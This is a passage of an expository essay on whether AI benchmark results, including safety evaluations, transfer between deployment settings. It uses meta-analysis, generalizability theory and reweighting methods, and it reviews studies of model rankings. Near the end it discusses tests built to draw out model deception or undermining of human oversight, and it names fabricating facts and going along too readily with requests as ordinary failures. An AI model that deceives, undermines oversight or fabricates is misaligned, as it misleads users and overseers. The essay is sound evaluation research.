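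A percentage is a poor basis for this decision because it depends on the size of the studies. Suppose the true correlations between a benchmark and safe behaviour average 0.50 and vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.10. If each hospital compares 12 models, sampling error will account for about 84% of the variance, and the 75% rule will usually lead to the conclusion that hospitals don't differ. If the same hospitals each compare 100 models on the same benchmark, sampling error will account for only 36%, and the rule will lead to the opposite conclusion. A 90% threshold catches the difference when each hospital compares 12 models, but it would also fail if the studies were small enough.

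Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1988), in *Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity*, replied that the critics had ignored most of the published evidence against situational specificity and had treated the 75% rule as the only test of it. They said the critics had also confused testing whether variation is exactly zero with estimating how large it is. In their view, the complaint about the rule was about low statistical power, a poor chance of detecting real differences, which earlier studies had already covered. They added that none of these criticisms affected how employers used the results.

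A side dispute was about how to average correlations. James and colleagues wanted analysts to convert each correlation r to Fisher's z, ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], before averaging, because the sampling error of z hardly depends on the size of the correlation. The method's defenders replied that this inflates the estimate of validity. The choice matters when studies are small. Averaging the ten hospital correlations through z gives 0.56 instead of 0.50, though the share of variance explained by sampling error stays at 65%. In a rejoinder printed with the reply, James and colleagues stood by their recommendations and raised the possibility that the method needed a new mathematical model.

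The reply is right about the weak claim, which rests on an estimate of the remaining variation and doesn't require it to be zero. The charge of fallacy applies more to the strong claim. Scientists often support a theory by confirming its predictions, which is reasonable when rival theories predict something else. But "no real differences" and "modest real differences" often predict nearly the same data, particularly when studies are small, so data that fit the first do little to rule out the second.

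Six years later, some of the same critics identified a problem that affects the estimate too. The method assumes that artefacts and real differences are independent, so that an analyst can subtract one to find the other. In *Validity Generalization in the Context of Situational Models*, James, Mulaik and colleagues (1992) argued that at least one artefact, the reliability of the criterion, may depend on the same features of a workplace that change validity. For example, a hospital with strict supervision might both log a model's errors more consistently and give the model fewer opportunities to make them. Subtracting the effect of inconsistent logging could then also remove part of a real difference between hospitals. James and colleagues recommended choosing likely moderators in advance and including them in the study.

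### What an AI evaluator would claim, and the data it would take

An AI evaluator with this view would tell a new hospital that it can rely on a safety benchmark without running its own validation study, because the benchmark has ranked models usefully in nearly all the hospitals studied. An evaluator with a stronger version of the view would add that the benchmark works equally well in all similar hospitals, so a small local study could only mislead.

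Both claims are about whether rankings carry over between settings. A regulator can't use pooled correlations, however many there are, to determine whether a model's rate in use stays below a fixed ceiling. To determine that, evaluators would have to pool the differences between test rates and rates in use.

The evaluator could also discount some discouraging results because the samples are small. Gupta and colleagues tested five models and found a correlation of −0.13 between refusing in chat and acting safely with tools. If the true correlation were 0.50, samples of five models would give a result that low about one time in six. The objection is fair, but five models also can't show that the true correlation is 0.50.

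To support even the weak claim, evaluators would need data from many settings, with many models in each and a measure of behaviour in actual use. With the same average and real variation as in the hospital example, 50 settings with 12 models each would narrow the 95% interval for the remaining standard deviation to about 0.07 to 0.27. Ten settings with 60 models each would give a wider interval, about 0.10 to 0.36, from the same number of measurements. Evaluators who want to know how much settings differ should therefore generally add settings before they add models. They should also measure some models twice to estimate reliability, and include results that vendors would prefer not to publish, just as the clerical database included unpublished studies.

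AI data also violate an assumption that employment data mostly satisfy. The sampling-error formula treats the people in each study as an independent sample. The ten hospitals met that condition only because each drew its own models from a large pool, but most real hospitals would probably test the same dozen popular models. If those models happen to make the benchmark look better than it is, they will tend to do so at every hospital, so chance will shift the average without adding much variation between hospitals. Subtracting the full sampling variance would then remove too much and hide real differences between them.

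Including closely related models has the opposite effect because it increases sampling error. If 12 models provide only as much information as six independent ones, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.34, more than the 0.28 observed, and the analysis would find no real variation. An evaluator would have to estimate both effects before trusting the 65% figure.

With a sound estimate of the variation, a hospital could still run its own study and combine the result with the earlier ones. Schmidt and Hunter's 1977 model was already Bayesian: it used earlier results as a starting point for judging new ones. *Implications of Empirical Bayes Meta-analysis for Test Validation* (2001) develops this into an explicit method for weighing a local study against earlier meta-analyses. Each source is weighted in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose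 an eleventh hospital tests 12 models and finds a correlation of 0.05. The earlier ten hospitals give a starting estimate of 0.50 with a variance of 0.028, and the new study has a sampling variance of 0.051. The local result therefore gets about 35% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.34.

Under the strong claim, if the ten hospitals have established the average precisely, the starting variance is zero, so the local result would get no weight and the estimate would stay at 0.50. Under the weak claim, if the eleventh hospital had tested 100 models and still found 0.05, its study would get 83% of the weight and the estimate would fall to 0.13.

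## The view that transfer depends on identifiable conditions

On the third view of transfer, some validity carries over to new settings, the amount really varies, and researchers should find out which features of a setting it varies with. In the last example, the eleventh hospital found a correlation of 0.05 between benchmark and safe behaviour, while ten others averaged 0.50. Combining the two results gives the hospital a better estimate, but doesn't show whether something about its wards makes the benchmark less useful, which is the question to pursue on this view.

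LeBreton, Schoen and James described this middle ground in a 2017 handbook chapter that DeSimone and Fezzey summarize. James had accused validity generalization of a logical fallacy in 1986. The chapter places the older views at opposite ends of a continuum. Between them, validity varies across settings for real reasons, but some validity is present in every setting.

Cortina (2003), in *Apples and Oranges (and Pears, Oh My!)*, distinguished showing that an effect exists across settings from estimating its size, which requires accounting for moderators. In DeSimone and Fezzey's example, integrity is associated with less workplace misconduct in most contexts, but the strength of the association varies. A hospital that wants the safer of two models may only need to know that models with higher scores are usually safer. If the safer model costs twice as much, the hospital also needs to know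 how much safer it is likely to be.

Cortina's standard for showing that an effect exists is that the average across studies differs statistically from zero. This standard is easy to meet, even when the effect reverses in some settings. If true validities average .20 with a standard deviation of .20, the average will differ significantly from zero given enough studies, yet the test will have negative validity in about one setting in six. The 90% credibility value, which is −.06 in this example, is a better warning of such reversals.

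### The evidence against uniform validity

Cortina reviewed the meta-analyses that the *Journal of Applied Psychology* published from 1978 to 1997 and found that artefacts typically explained only 21.7% of the variance between studies. The 1993 clerical study's figure of 87% probably differs because of subject matter, and perhaps study size. Cortina also found that researchers were very inconsistent in how they searched for moderators and reported the results.

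Tett, Hundley and Christiansen challenged generalization more directly in *Meta-analysis and the Myth of Generalizability* (2017). They examined 741 aggregations, each a pooled estimate from a group of studies, and compared broad groups with narrower ones defined by moderators. Accounting for moderators cut the leftover variation by 73.1% on average. Sorting studies by their real features shouldn't remove so much variation if it came only from uncorrected artefacts. Only 4.6% of the aggregations met the standards that Tett and colleagues considered strict enough to justify generalizing.

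The 73.1% reduction is in variance, so the standard deviation falls by only about half. In the hospital example, the same reduction would lower the standard deviation of true correlations from 0.17 to 0.09. The middle 80% of hospitals would then have true correlations between about 0.39 and 0.61, instead of 0.29 and 0.71. That would be a worthwhile gain, but hospitals of the same type would still differ.

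Schmidt and colleagues wrote their 2017 defence in reply to this paper, and Tett and colleagues were the critics they accused of confusing the average validity with the whole distribution. That complaint is a good answer to the 4.6% figure, because an estimate can be far too imprecise to stand in for one firm's validity and still show that the test is worth using in nearly every firm. It is a poor answer to the 73.1% figure, which is evidence against the strong claim that validity is the same across similar jobs, at least outside the standard clerical abilities. DeSimone and Fezzey call the strongest form of validity generalization "indefensible" and the choice between the two older views a false dichotomy. They also draw on Tett and colleagues to describe a trade-off between precision and generality, in which "X is positively related to Y" will hold in more places than "the correlation is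 between .40 and .50".

Defenders of validity generalization already accept at least one moderator, the mental demands of the job. The remaining disagreement is about how many other features matter and how narrowly an evaluator must define "similar" jobs.

### How researchers look for moderators

The simplest method is to divide the studies into subgroups and pool each separately. An analyst might separate studies of hospitals where staff approve every action from the rest, then compare the two groups' average correlations. Gonzalez-Mulé and Aguinis (2018), in *Advancing Theory by Assessing Boundary Conditions With Metaregression*, describe two drawbacks. Subgroups force features that vary by degree, such as how closely staff supervise the system, into crude categories like "low" and "high". They also let the analyst examine only one feature at a time.

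Metaregression avoids both problems by treating each study's result as the thing to predict:

yᵢ = B₀ + B₁xᵢ₁ + B₂xᵢ₂ + … + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the correlation in study i, and each x is a feature of that study. Each B is the change in the correlation when its feature rises by one unit. Real variation that the features don't explain is uᵢ, and eᵢ is sampling error. Larger studies get more weight. The validities reported for cognitive ability range from .39 to .74, so if analysts scored jobs from 1 to 5 for mental demands, B would be about .09 per step.

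A metaregression has only as many data points as there are studies, which is usually a small number. Suppose a safety benchmark has a true correlation of 0.60 with safe behaviour at hospitals where staff approve each action and 0.40 elsewhere. With five hospitals of each kind, each comparing 12 models, an analyst would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference, even if nothing else made the correlation vary between hospitals. An 80% chance would take about 40 hospitals in total. Gonzalez-Mulé and Aguinis reviewed 63 articles that used metaregression, and none reported calculating its chance of detecting a real moderator. When such a study finds no moderators, readers therefore can't tell whether none existed or the analysis failed to detect them.

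Analysts who test many features can mistake chance differences for real effects. If they test 20 unrelated features that make no difference, each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Splitting the results by a feature chosen because it separates high results from low ones will also reduce the leftover variance, even if the feature has no effect. That is a good reason to name the moderators before looking at the results, as James and colleagues recommended in 1992.

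Features also tend to occur together. Hospitals that require approval might also be large, have better records and buy newer software, and with ten hospitals no regression can reliably separate the effects of these features. Reporting the correlations among the moderators would at least alert readers to the problem, but 78% of the articles in Gonzalez-Mulé and Aguinis's review omitted them. Moderators can also be correlated with flaws in the studies. *Why meta-analysis doesn't tell us what the data really mean* (1995) extends an argument by James and colleagues to cases where a moderator is correlated with errors in how studies selected their samples, using research on how well workers' assessments of their peers predict performance. In the hospital example, the sites with approval rules might have discarded their worst models before the study began.

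AI researchers can avoid much of this trouble by running experiments. A developer can run 12 models with an approval step and again without one, keeping everything else fixed. This works for features that a laboratory can reproduce, such as tools and system prompts, but the habits of a hospital's staff are harder to reproduce.

### How much variation comes from settings

Before looking for moderators, an evaluator would want to know how much there is to explain. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out at length in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), splits the variance in scores by source. If evaluators test every model in every setting, with several batches of prompts in each, the variance has four main parts:

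σ²(score) = σ²(model) + σ²(setting) + σ²(model × setting) + σ²(batch)

Variation in evaluation scores can be split into four parts. The model part is how much models differ on average across settings. The setting part is how much harder some settings are for all models. The interaction part is how much particular models do unusually well or badly in particular settings. The last part is noise from the choice of prompts and any other variation the study design can't separate from it.

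This split is useful because the setting part affects rates but not rankings. With s settings and b batches in each, the coefficient for rankings is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × setting)/s + σ²(batch)/(s × b)]

The coefficient for rates adds σ²(setting)/s to the denominator. Both coefficients range from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the scores better indicate how models would do on average across all settings of that kind.

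Suppose the four parts are 4, 9, 3 and 2, in squared percentage points of failure rate:

| Test design | Coefficient for rankings | Coefficient for rates |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, one batch | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| One setting, five batches | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Five settings, one batch each | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last two designs use the same number of prompts. Spreading them over five settings helps far more than adding prompts in one setting, because more prompts reduce only the batch noise.

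Even a perfect coefficient wouldn't predict a model's rate at a particular hospital. It describes the model's average across settings, and a new hospital's rate will still differ from that average by the setting and interaction parts. In this example those parts add up to 12, so the typical difference is about 3.5 percentage points, however many other hospitals the evaluators have tested. The theory also treats the tested settings as a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, but a handful of convenient test environments is rarely a random sample. To improve the forecast for a specific hospital, the evaluator has to find the features that account for the setting and interaction parts.

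### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Once evaluators know a feature that matters, they can sometimes correct for it without running a new test. Suppose a model fails on 1% of chat requests and 8% of requests that involve tools. The test contained 90% chat requests and 10% tool requests, but at the new hospital the mix is 40% and 60%. The overall failure rate is each type's rate multiplied by its share:

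Test: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 8% = 1.7%

Hospital: 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 8% = 5.2%

The model is no worse at either kind of request, but its overall failure rate triples. The mix can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model fails on 2% of chat requests and 4% of tool requests:

| Mix of requests | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chat, 10% tools | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 40% chat, 60% tools | 5.2% | 3.2% |

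A buyer who saw only the overall test scores would choose the first model. With separate scores for each type, the buyer could work out that the second is safer for this hospital.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when such calculations are legitimate in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011). Cortina used "transportability" for showing that an effect exists across settings, but Pearl and Bareinboim mean something stricter: researchers can calculate a result for a new population from experiments in the old one and observations in the new. One of their examples is an experiment in Los Angeles whose result a researcher wants to apply to New York, where the age distribution is different. If age is the only difference that matters, then

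P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here do(x) means that someone applies treatment x, y is the outcome and z is age. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The researcher takes the effect at each age from the experiment and weights it by New York's age distribution. In the hospital example, x is using the model, y is a failure and z is the type of request.

To decide whether a formula like this applies, the researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks where the two populations may differ. If a difference affects the outcome directly, rather than only through z, weighting by z is not enough. The diagram also helps the researcher choose z. Suppose long requests fail more often because they tend to be complicated, but requests at the new hospital are longer only because its software adds a standard header. Weighting by length would then predict extra failures that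 don't happen. The researcher can't detect this mistake from the data on length and failures, because it depends on why the requests are long.

### When reweighting fails

The calculation depends on the 1% and 8% failure rates staying the same in the new hospital. Suppose the 8% was an average of a 2% failure rate on requests to look something up and a 20% failure rate on requests to change a record, with twice as many lookups as changes. If the new hospital has twice as many changes as lookups, the failure rate for tool requests becomes 14%. The overall rate is then 8.8%, compared with the forecast of 5.2%. An evaluator who had recorded the two kinds of tool request separately could have forecast the higher rate.

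Sometimes no finer breakdown of the test data would help. The new hospital's software might return confusing error messages that make the model fail more often on every kind of tool request. A test run without that software has no data on those extra failures, so reweighting its results can't account for them. Reweighting also can't help if the test included no tool requests.

Even when the failure rate for each type of request holds in a new setting, the estimates for rare types can be imprecise. A test of 1,000 requests with the original mix includes only 100 that involve tools. Eight failures out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so the forecast for the hospital could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. A test designer who expects buyers to have different mixes should include plenty of every type, then weight the results to match each buyer's mix.

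### Reweighting with AI ratings

Real requests are more varied than two types, and people have to judge many of the outcomes. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating the average human rating of a system's outputs in a new setting. The method uses human ratings from the original test, where the raters or conversations may not match those in the new setting. Some ratings may also be missing systematically, for example because raters skip disturbing material. For the new setting, the method needs conversations and a description of the people whose opinions matter, but no human ratings.

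To fill the gap, they ask a language model to rate each output as a person with given characteristics would. These "persona" ratings are cheap but unreliable, so the researchers don't use them directly. They feed them into a second model that predicts human ratings, and then correct that model's errors:

estimate = average of μ̂ over the new setting + average of α̂ × (Y − μ̂) over the original test

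Y is an actual human rating and μ̂ is the predicted rating. The weight α̂ is larger for cases that are more common in the new setting than in the test, and for cases that raters often skipped.

In the earlier example, suppose the prediction model correctly predicts a 1% failure rate on chat requests but predicts only 5% on tool requests, where the true rate is 8%. With the hospital's mix of requests, its predictions average 3.4%. In the original test, tool requests failed three percentage points more often than predicted. They made up 10% of the test and will make up 60% of use, so each gets a weight of 6. The correction is 0.10 × 6 × 3 = 1.8 points, which raises the estimate to the true rate of 5.2%.

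If the predictions had been right, there would have been no errors to correct, and bad weights would not have mattered. The method is called "doubly robust" because either good predictions or good weights can be enough. When both are wrong, their errors multiply. If the evaluator had used a weight of 3 instead of 6, the estimate would have been 4.3%, which is too low but closer than the uncorrected 3.4%.

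Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of data where they knew the right answer. One had 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, with helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100 that GPT-5 generated in place of human ratings. The other had 300 conversations from DICES that people had rated for harmfulness from 1 to 4. The researchers varied how different the two settings were, how many ratings were missing and how good the persona ratings were. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average, so it should be about 95%.

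| Method | PRISM: average error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: average error | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier combined method | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust method | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust method was the most accurate on both sets, though its intervals on DICES were still somewhat overconfident. Reweighting alone was worse than making no correction. With two types of request, the weights are simple fractions, but with free text a model has to estimate them, and a few bad estimates can ruin the average. Guerdan and colleagues' best version learns the combined weight directly, which worked better than estimating its two parts separately and dividing them.

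These results come from simulations, so they don't show how well the method would work in an actual deployment. The method also assumes that the same kind of person would give the same kind of output the same rating in both settings. That assumption failed when the hospital's tool requests shifted from lookups to changes. If the evaluator had recorded only "chat" or "tool", this method would also have given 5.2% instead of 8.8%. The method needs sample conversations from the new setting too, which a developer may not have for a new kind of product.

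### Rules for borrowing another employer's evidence

American employment regulators wrote a version of the conditional view into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines call for evidence of validity when a selection procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. An employer may rely on another employer's study, or a test publisher's, under conditions that the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists in the copy for federal contractors:

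- The study clearly demonstrates that the test is valid.
- Workers in the two jobs "perform substantially the same major work behaviors", according to an analysis of both jobs.
- The study examined whether the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the borrowing employer's labour market. If it didn't, and the employer can't feasibly study this itself, the employer may use the study for the time being.
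- No other variables in the study are likely to affect validity significantly. If there are any, the employer has to run its own study or follow the rules for tests without validation.

Under a similar rule, a study that covers more than one of an organization's sites can serve them all, unless some variable is likely to change validity significantly. The Guidelines also rule out relying on a test's name or reputation, promotional literature, testimonials or how widely others use it. That rule would exclude much of the case for buying an AI model on its benchmark scores, including the assumption, which Raji and colleagues criticized, that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

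The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. A Justice Department opinion in June 2026 concluded that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, and the government's personnel office removed references to them from federal hiring rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind them, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The Justice Department's objection is legal, and the conditions for borrowing a study make statistical sense whether or not the Guidelines remain in force.

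A hospital could apply these conditions to another hospital's test of an AI system. It would check that the system does the same work in both places, with the same tools and permissions, and that the test covered the languages and needs of its own patients. The last condition is harder to meet because the Guidelines don't list the variables likely to affect validity, and researchers are only beginning to compile such a list for AI systems.

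## Whether model rankings agree from one test to another

Suppose one benchmark ranks model A above model B and another ranks B above A. Someone who believes in validity generalization would suspect that both benchmarks measure much the same ability and that a few lucky answers swapped the order. Someone who doubts it would say that B may really be better at whatever the second benchmark tests. Leaderboard operators effectively take the first view when they summarize each model with one average score, a practice that Federiakin (2025) calls simplistic in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*.

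Psychologists debated whether people's rankings agree from one test to another before the same question arose for AI models. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among tests.

### A strong general factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for a general factor in AI scores, using a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The snapshot covers 421 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Eight benchmarks test academic knowledge, scientific coding, handling of long documents and instruction following. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they imitate paid work, such as professional tasks or customer service at a bank. The main results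 use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Two benchmarks that agree this closely will typically put about four pairs of models in five in the same order. If all twelve correlated equally, at r, a single dimension would account for this share of the total variance:

(1 + 11r) / 12

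The share is 8% when r is 0 and 81% when r is 0.79. The actual share was 79.4%, so the scores look much like one general ability plus something specific to each benchmark.

Factor analysis sets aside the variance specific to each benchmark and divides the shared variance among factors. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Parallel analysis, a standard check, keeps only the dimensions that explain more variance than random data would. Only the first dimension passed, with a strength of 9.53 against a random threshold of 1.79. The second scored 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57.

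The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date and set the number of factors to three, they did load together on one factor. But a test of broad knowledge loaded on that factor more heavily than two of the economic benchmarks did, so "economic ability" would be a poor name for it.

Zhu also withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, since the estimated reduction in squared error is 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse overall. Three factors also improved the predictions for most of the non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work.

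The 77% figure slightly overstates the general factor's predictive power, because the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the eleven predictors. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four at once would be a stricter test. Predictions from the average are also typically off by about 0.47 standard deviations. If the average puts one model a standard deviation above another, their order on the withheld benchmark will match about 93% of the time. For models a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the order will match only about 65% of the time, and buyers often choose between closely matched models.

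A model's rank on most tests is a useful guide to its rank on another, which supports the weak claim of validity generalization, at least between benchmarks. These results count slightly against the strong claim, because the tests differ in ways that a single number doesn't capture.

### Is the general factor just model size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar factor in very different data, covering 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. In a plain factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. But the tasks were less uniform than Zhu's benchmarks. Their correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with an average of 0.64, and parallel analysis kept five factors.

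The larger sample does not by itself explain why Kearns found more factors than Zhu. Even with a huge number of models, the random threshold would fall only to about 1, and Zhu's second dimension, at 0.91, would still be below it. More likely, the puzzles or the open models vary more.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for model size, since bigger models do better on nearly everything. Size accounted for about 47% of the variation in the factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size leaves much of the agreement unexplained. Size may also be a cause of general ability, in which case the factor could reflect real ability even though size predicts part of it.

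The thesis goes further with a new statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities. The dominant factor then splits into three large ones, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. The evidence for this is weak, because a version of the new model that ignored size split the variance almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%). Both versions transform the scores to allow for guessing and for levelling off near the top of the scale, and this transformation, rather than size, seems to have broken up the factor. In Zhu's data, however, a related transformation raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

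The number of factors evidently depends on the method used. Zhu mentions one earlier study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. Predicting scores on a withheld test is more useful to a buyer, who wants to know which model will do better and has little reason to care how many abilities lie behind the scores. Kearns's model made these predictions somewhat better than an existing method on average, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

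### A contest where the rankings came apart

The best-known counterexample is an industrial maintenance contest for AI agents, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Of the 149 registered teams, only 24 scored above zero. Organizers scored each entry on 11 public scenarios and then on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar kinds of equipment. Public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 on the planning track, where 20 teams rewrote the prompts that tell an agent how to plan a job. The correlation was −0.13 on the execution track, where 13 teams rewrote the code that carries out a fixed plan. The leading execution team fell from 73% to 45%, while two teams rose from 45% to 64%.

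All the teams had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared their engineering rather than different models. It is still a fair test of whether a leaderboard position carries over to new tasks.

Fisher's transformation makes it possible to test whether the two correlations really differ:

z(0.69) − z(−0.13) = 0.85 − (−0.13) = 0.98

standard error = √[1/(20 − 3) + 1/(13 − 3)] = 0.40

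The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and a gap this large would appear only about 1.4% of the time if the true correlation were the same on both tracks. On its face, this is decent evidence that model rankings carry over for planning but not for execution.

But the calculation assumes that someone chose these two tracks before seeing the results, whereas people discuss this contest because its results are striking. If 20 contests each had two tracks with equal true correlations, the chance of at least one gap this large would be about 25%. The formula also assumes that each track has different teams, but 11 teams are ranked on both.

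The scores are also crude. A team that can solve 55% of such tasks will typically score about 15 percentage points above or below that on a set of 11. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores, so many were tied. The organizers also advanced each team's best public entry, which favours entries that scored well by luck on the public scenarios. Even if the gap is real, comparing the two tracks can't show its cause, because they differ in too many ways.

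In a later position paper, Patel and colleagues propose judging benchmarks by how well their rankings carry over. They consider the execution result only suggestive, and also cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. To settle the matter, they propose testing rankings on held-out scenarios, on new types of equipment and on reworded or cluttered requests. For their position to hold, the rank correlation must be below 0.85 on at least two of these three tests, among other conditions.

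The proposal is right to set a threshold for failure in advance, but this one is too easy to meet. Unreliable measurement lowers a correlation, as it did with supervisors' ratings, and here both tests are unreliable. If each has a reliability of 0.80 and both measure exactly the same ability, they will correlate at only 0.80, which the proposal would count as a failure to transfer. Researchers need to know how reliable each ranking is before they can separate noise from real differences.

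### Ranking models and ranking finished systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for 22 agent benchmarks. Its main analysis uses nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It applies generalizability theory, with scaffolds in place of the settings in the earlier example.

The estimated reliability of a ranking depends heavily on whether it compares complete systems or the underlying models. For complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks. For the underlying models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A company buying a finished coding agent can therefore trust a ranking that would mislead a developer who wants to use one of the same models in different software.

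Changing the scaffold can reorder the models on the same tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, the expected agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.85. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it was 0.15, but the 95% interval is wide, from almost zero to 0.58, because few scaffolds are available to compare.

Adding more tasks can make model rankings only so reliable. In the earlier example with settings, unlimited prompts in a single setting would have raised the coefficient for rankings only to 0.57, compared with 0.80 for one batch in each of five settings. Scaffolds limit reliability in the same way, because more tasks can't average away the advantage that some models get from a particular scaffold. In the real data, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

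Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They also combined results from the nine benchmarks in two ways and compared the resulting rankings with those from four outside benchmarks. A simple average of scores ordered about 73% of model pairs the same way as the outside benchmarks, compared with about 89% for their adjusted estimates. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

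This fits both sides of the argument. A general ability shows up across agent benchmarks, but a single benchmark with one or two scaffolds measures it poorly. The scaffold is also a moderator of the kind the conditional view predicts, and its effect is much larger on some benchmarks than on others.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that rankings hold when the scaffold changes, which seems at first to contradict the point above. The study tested whether a developer could recover a full benchmark's result by running only some of its tasks. It used eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, and evaluated the method on agents that were not used to choose the tasks.

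| New agents | Rank correlation | Variance in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 90% |
| All agents with a new scaffold | 0.92 | 65% |
| A random fifth of agents | 0.90 | 54% |

These figures use whichever way of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. Even so, predictions of the agents' order were much more accurate than predictions of their scores. On Online-Mind2Web, score predictions for new scaffolds were worse than guessing the average, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

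The two studies, which share much of their data, are compatible because Ndzomga ranked complete systems, and Hardy and colleagues also found rankings of complete systems reliable. They report, however, that scores are substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Both results give a regulator who needs to know a failure rate reason for caution, because a failure rate is a score.

Ndzomga's correlations also look higher than they would between separate tests, because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark. If the scores on two equal halves of a benchmark correlate at r, each half will correlate with the whole at √[(1 + r)/2]. Even if the halves were unrelated, each would correlate with the whole at 0.71. Ndzomga's best method, choosing tasks of middling difficulty, gave an average correlation of 0.94 with roughly half the tasks or fewer. For equal halves, that would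 correspond to a correlation of about 0.77 between them, close to the average in Zhu's data.

### Two safety tests in close agreement

Most of this evidence concerns capability. For safety, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares two very different tests. The first uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models and agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had 15 models from four companies write new replies to 10,000 prompts from WildChat. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, flagged any reply it classified as misaligned. The second test is Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations meant to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight.

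Eleven models had results from both tests. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Even with so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.90 to 0.99.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the tests and say they don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad safety tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, inexpensive tests on everyday conversations could help identify models that are dangerous in rarer situations. Alternatively, common failures, such as inventing facts or going along with requests too readily, may drive Petri's overall score too. In that case, both tests measure general quality, and their agreement is little evidence about deception or sabotage.

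The WildChat ranking almost certainly reflects ordinary failures, since about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were just a greeting. Researchers could check whether Petri's ranking does too by scoring its high-stakes failures separately and seeing whether the two rankings still agree.

The published Petri chart left some models unlabelled, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred their names from release dates and may have misidentified some. Scores on both tests also followed a similar trend over time, which alone can make rankings agree. The judge, an OpenAI model, might favour models from its own company. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the WildChat ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

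### Why agreement between tests is not evidence about deployment

Two tests can agree almost perfectly and both fail to predict what happens in use. Let A and B be the tests and Y the models' behaviour in deployment. If A and B correlate at r(AB), and B correlates with Y at r(BY), then A's correlation with Y must lie within this range:

r(AB) × r(BY) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BY)²)]

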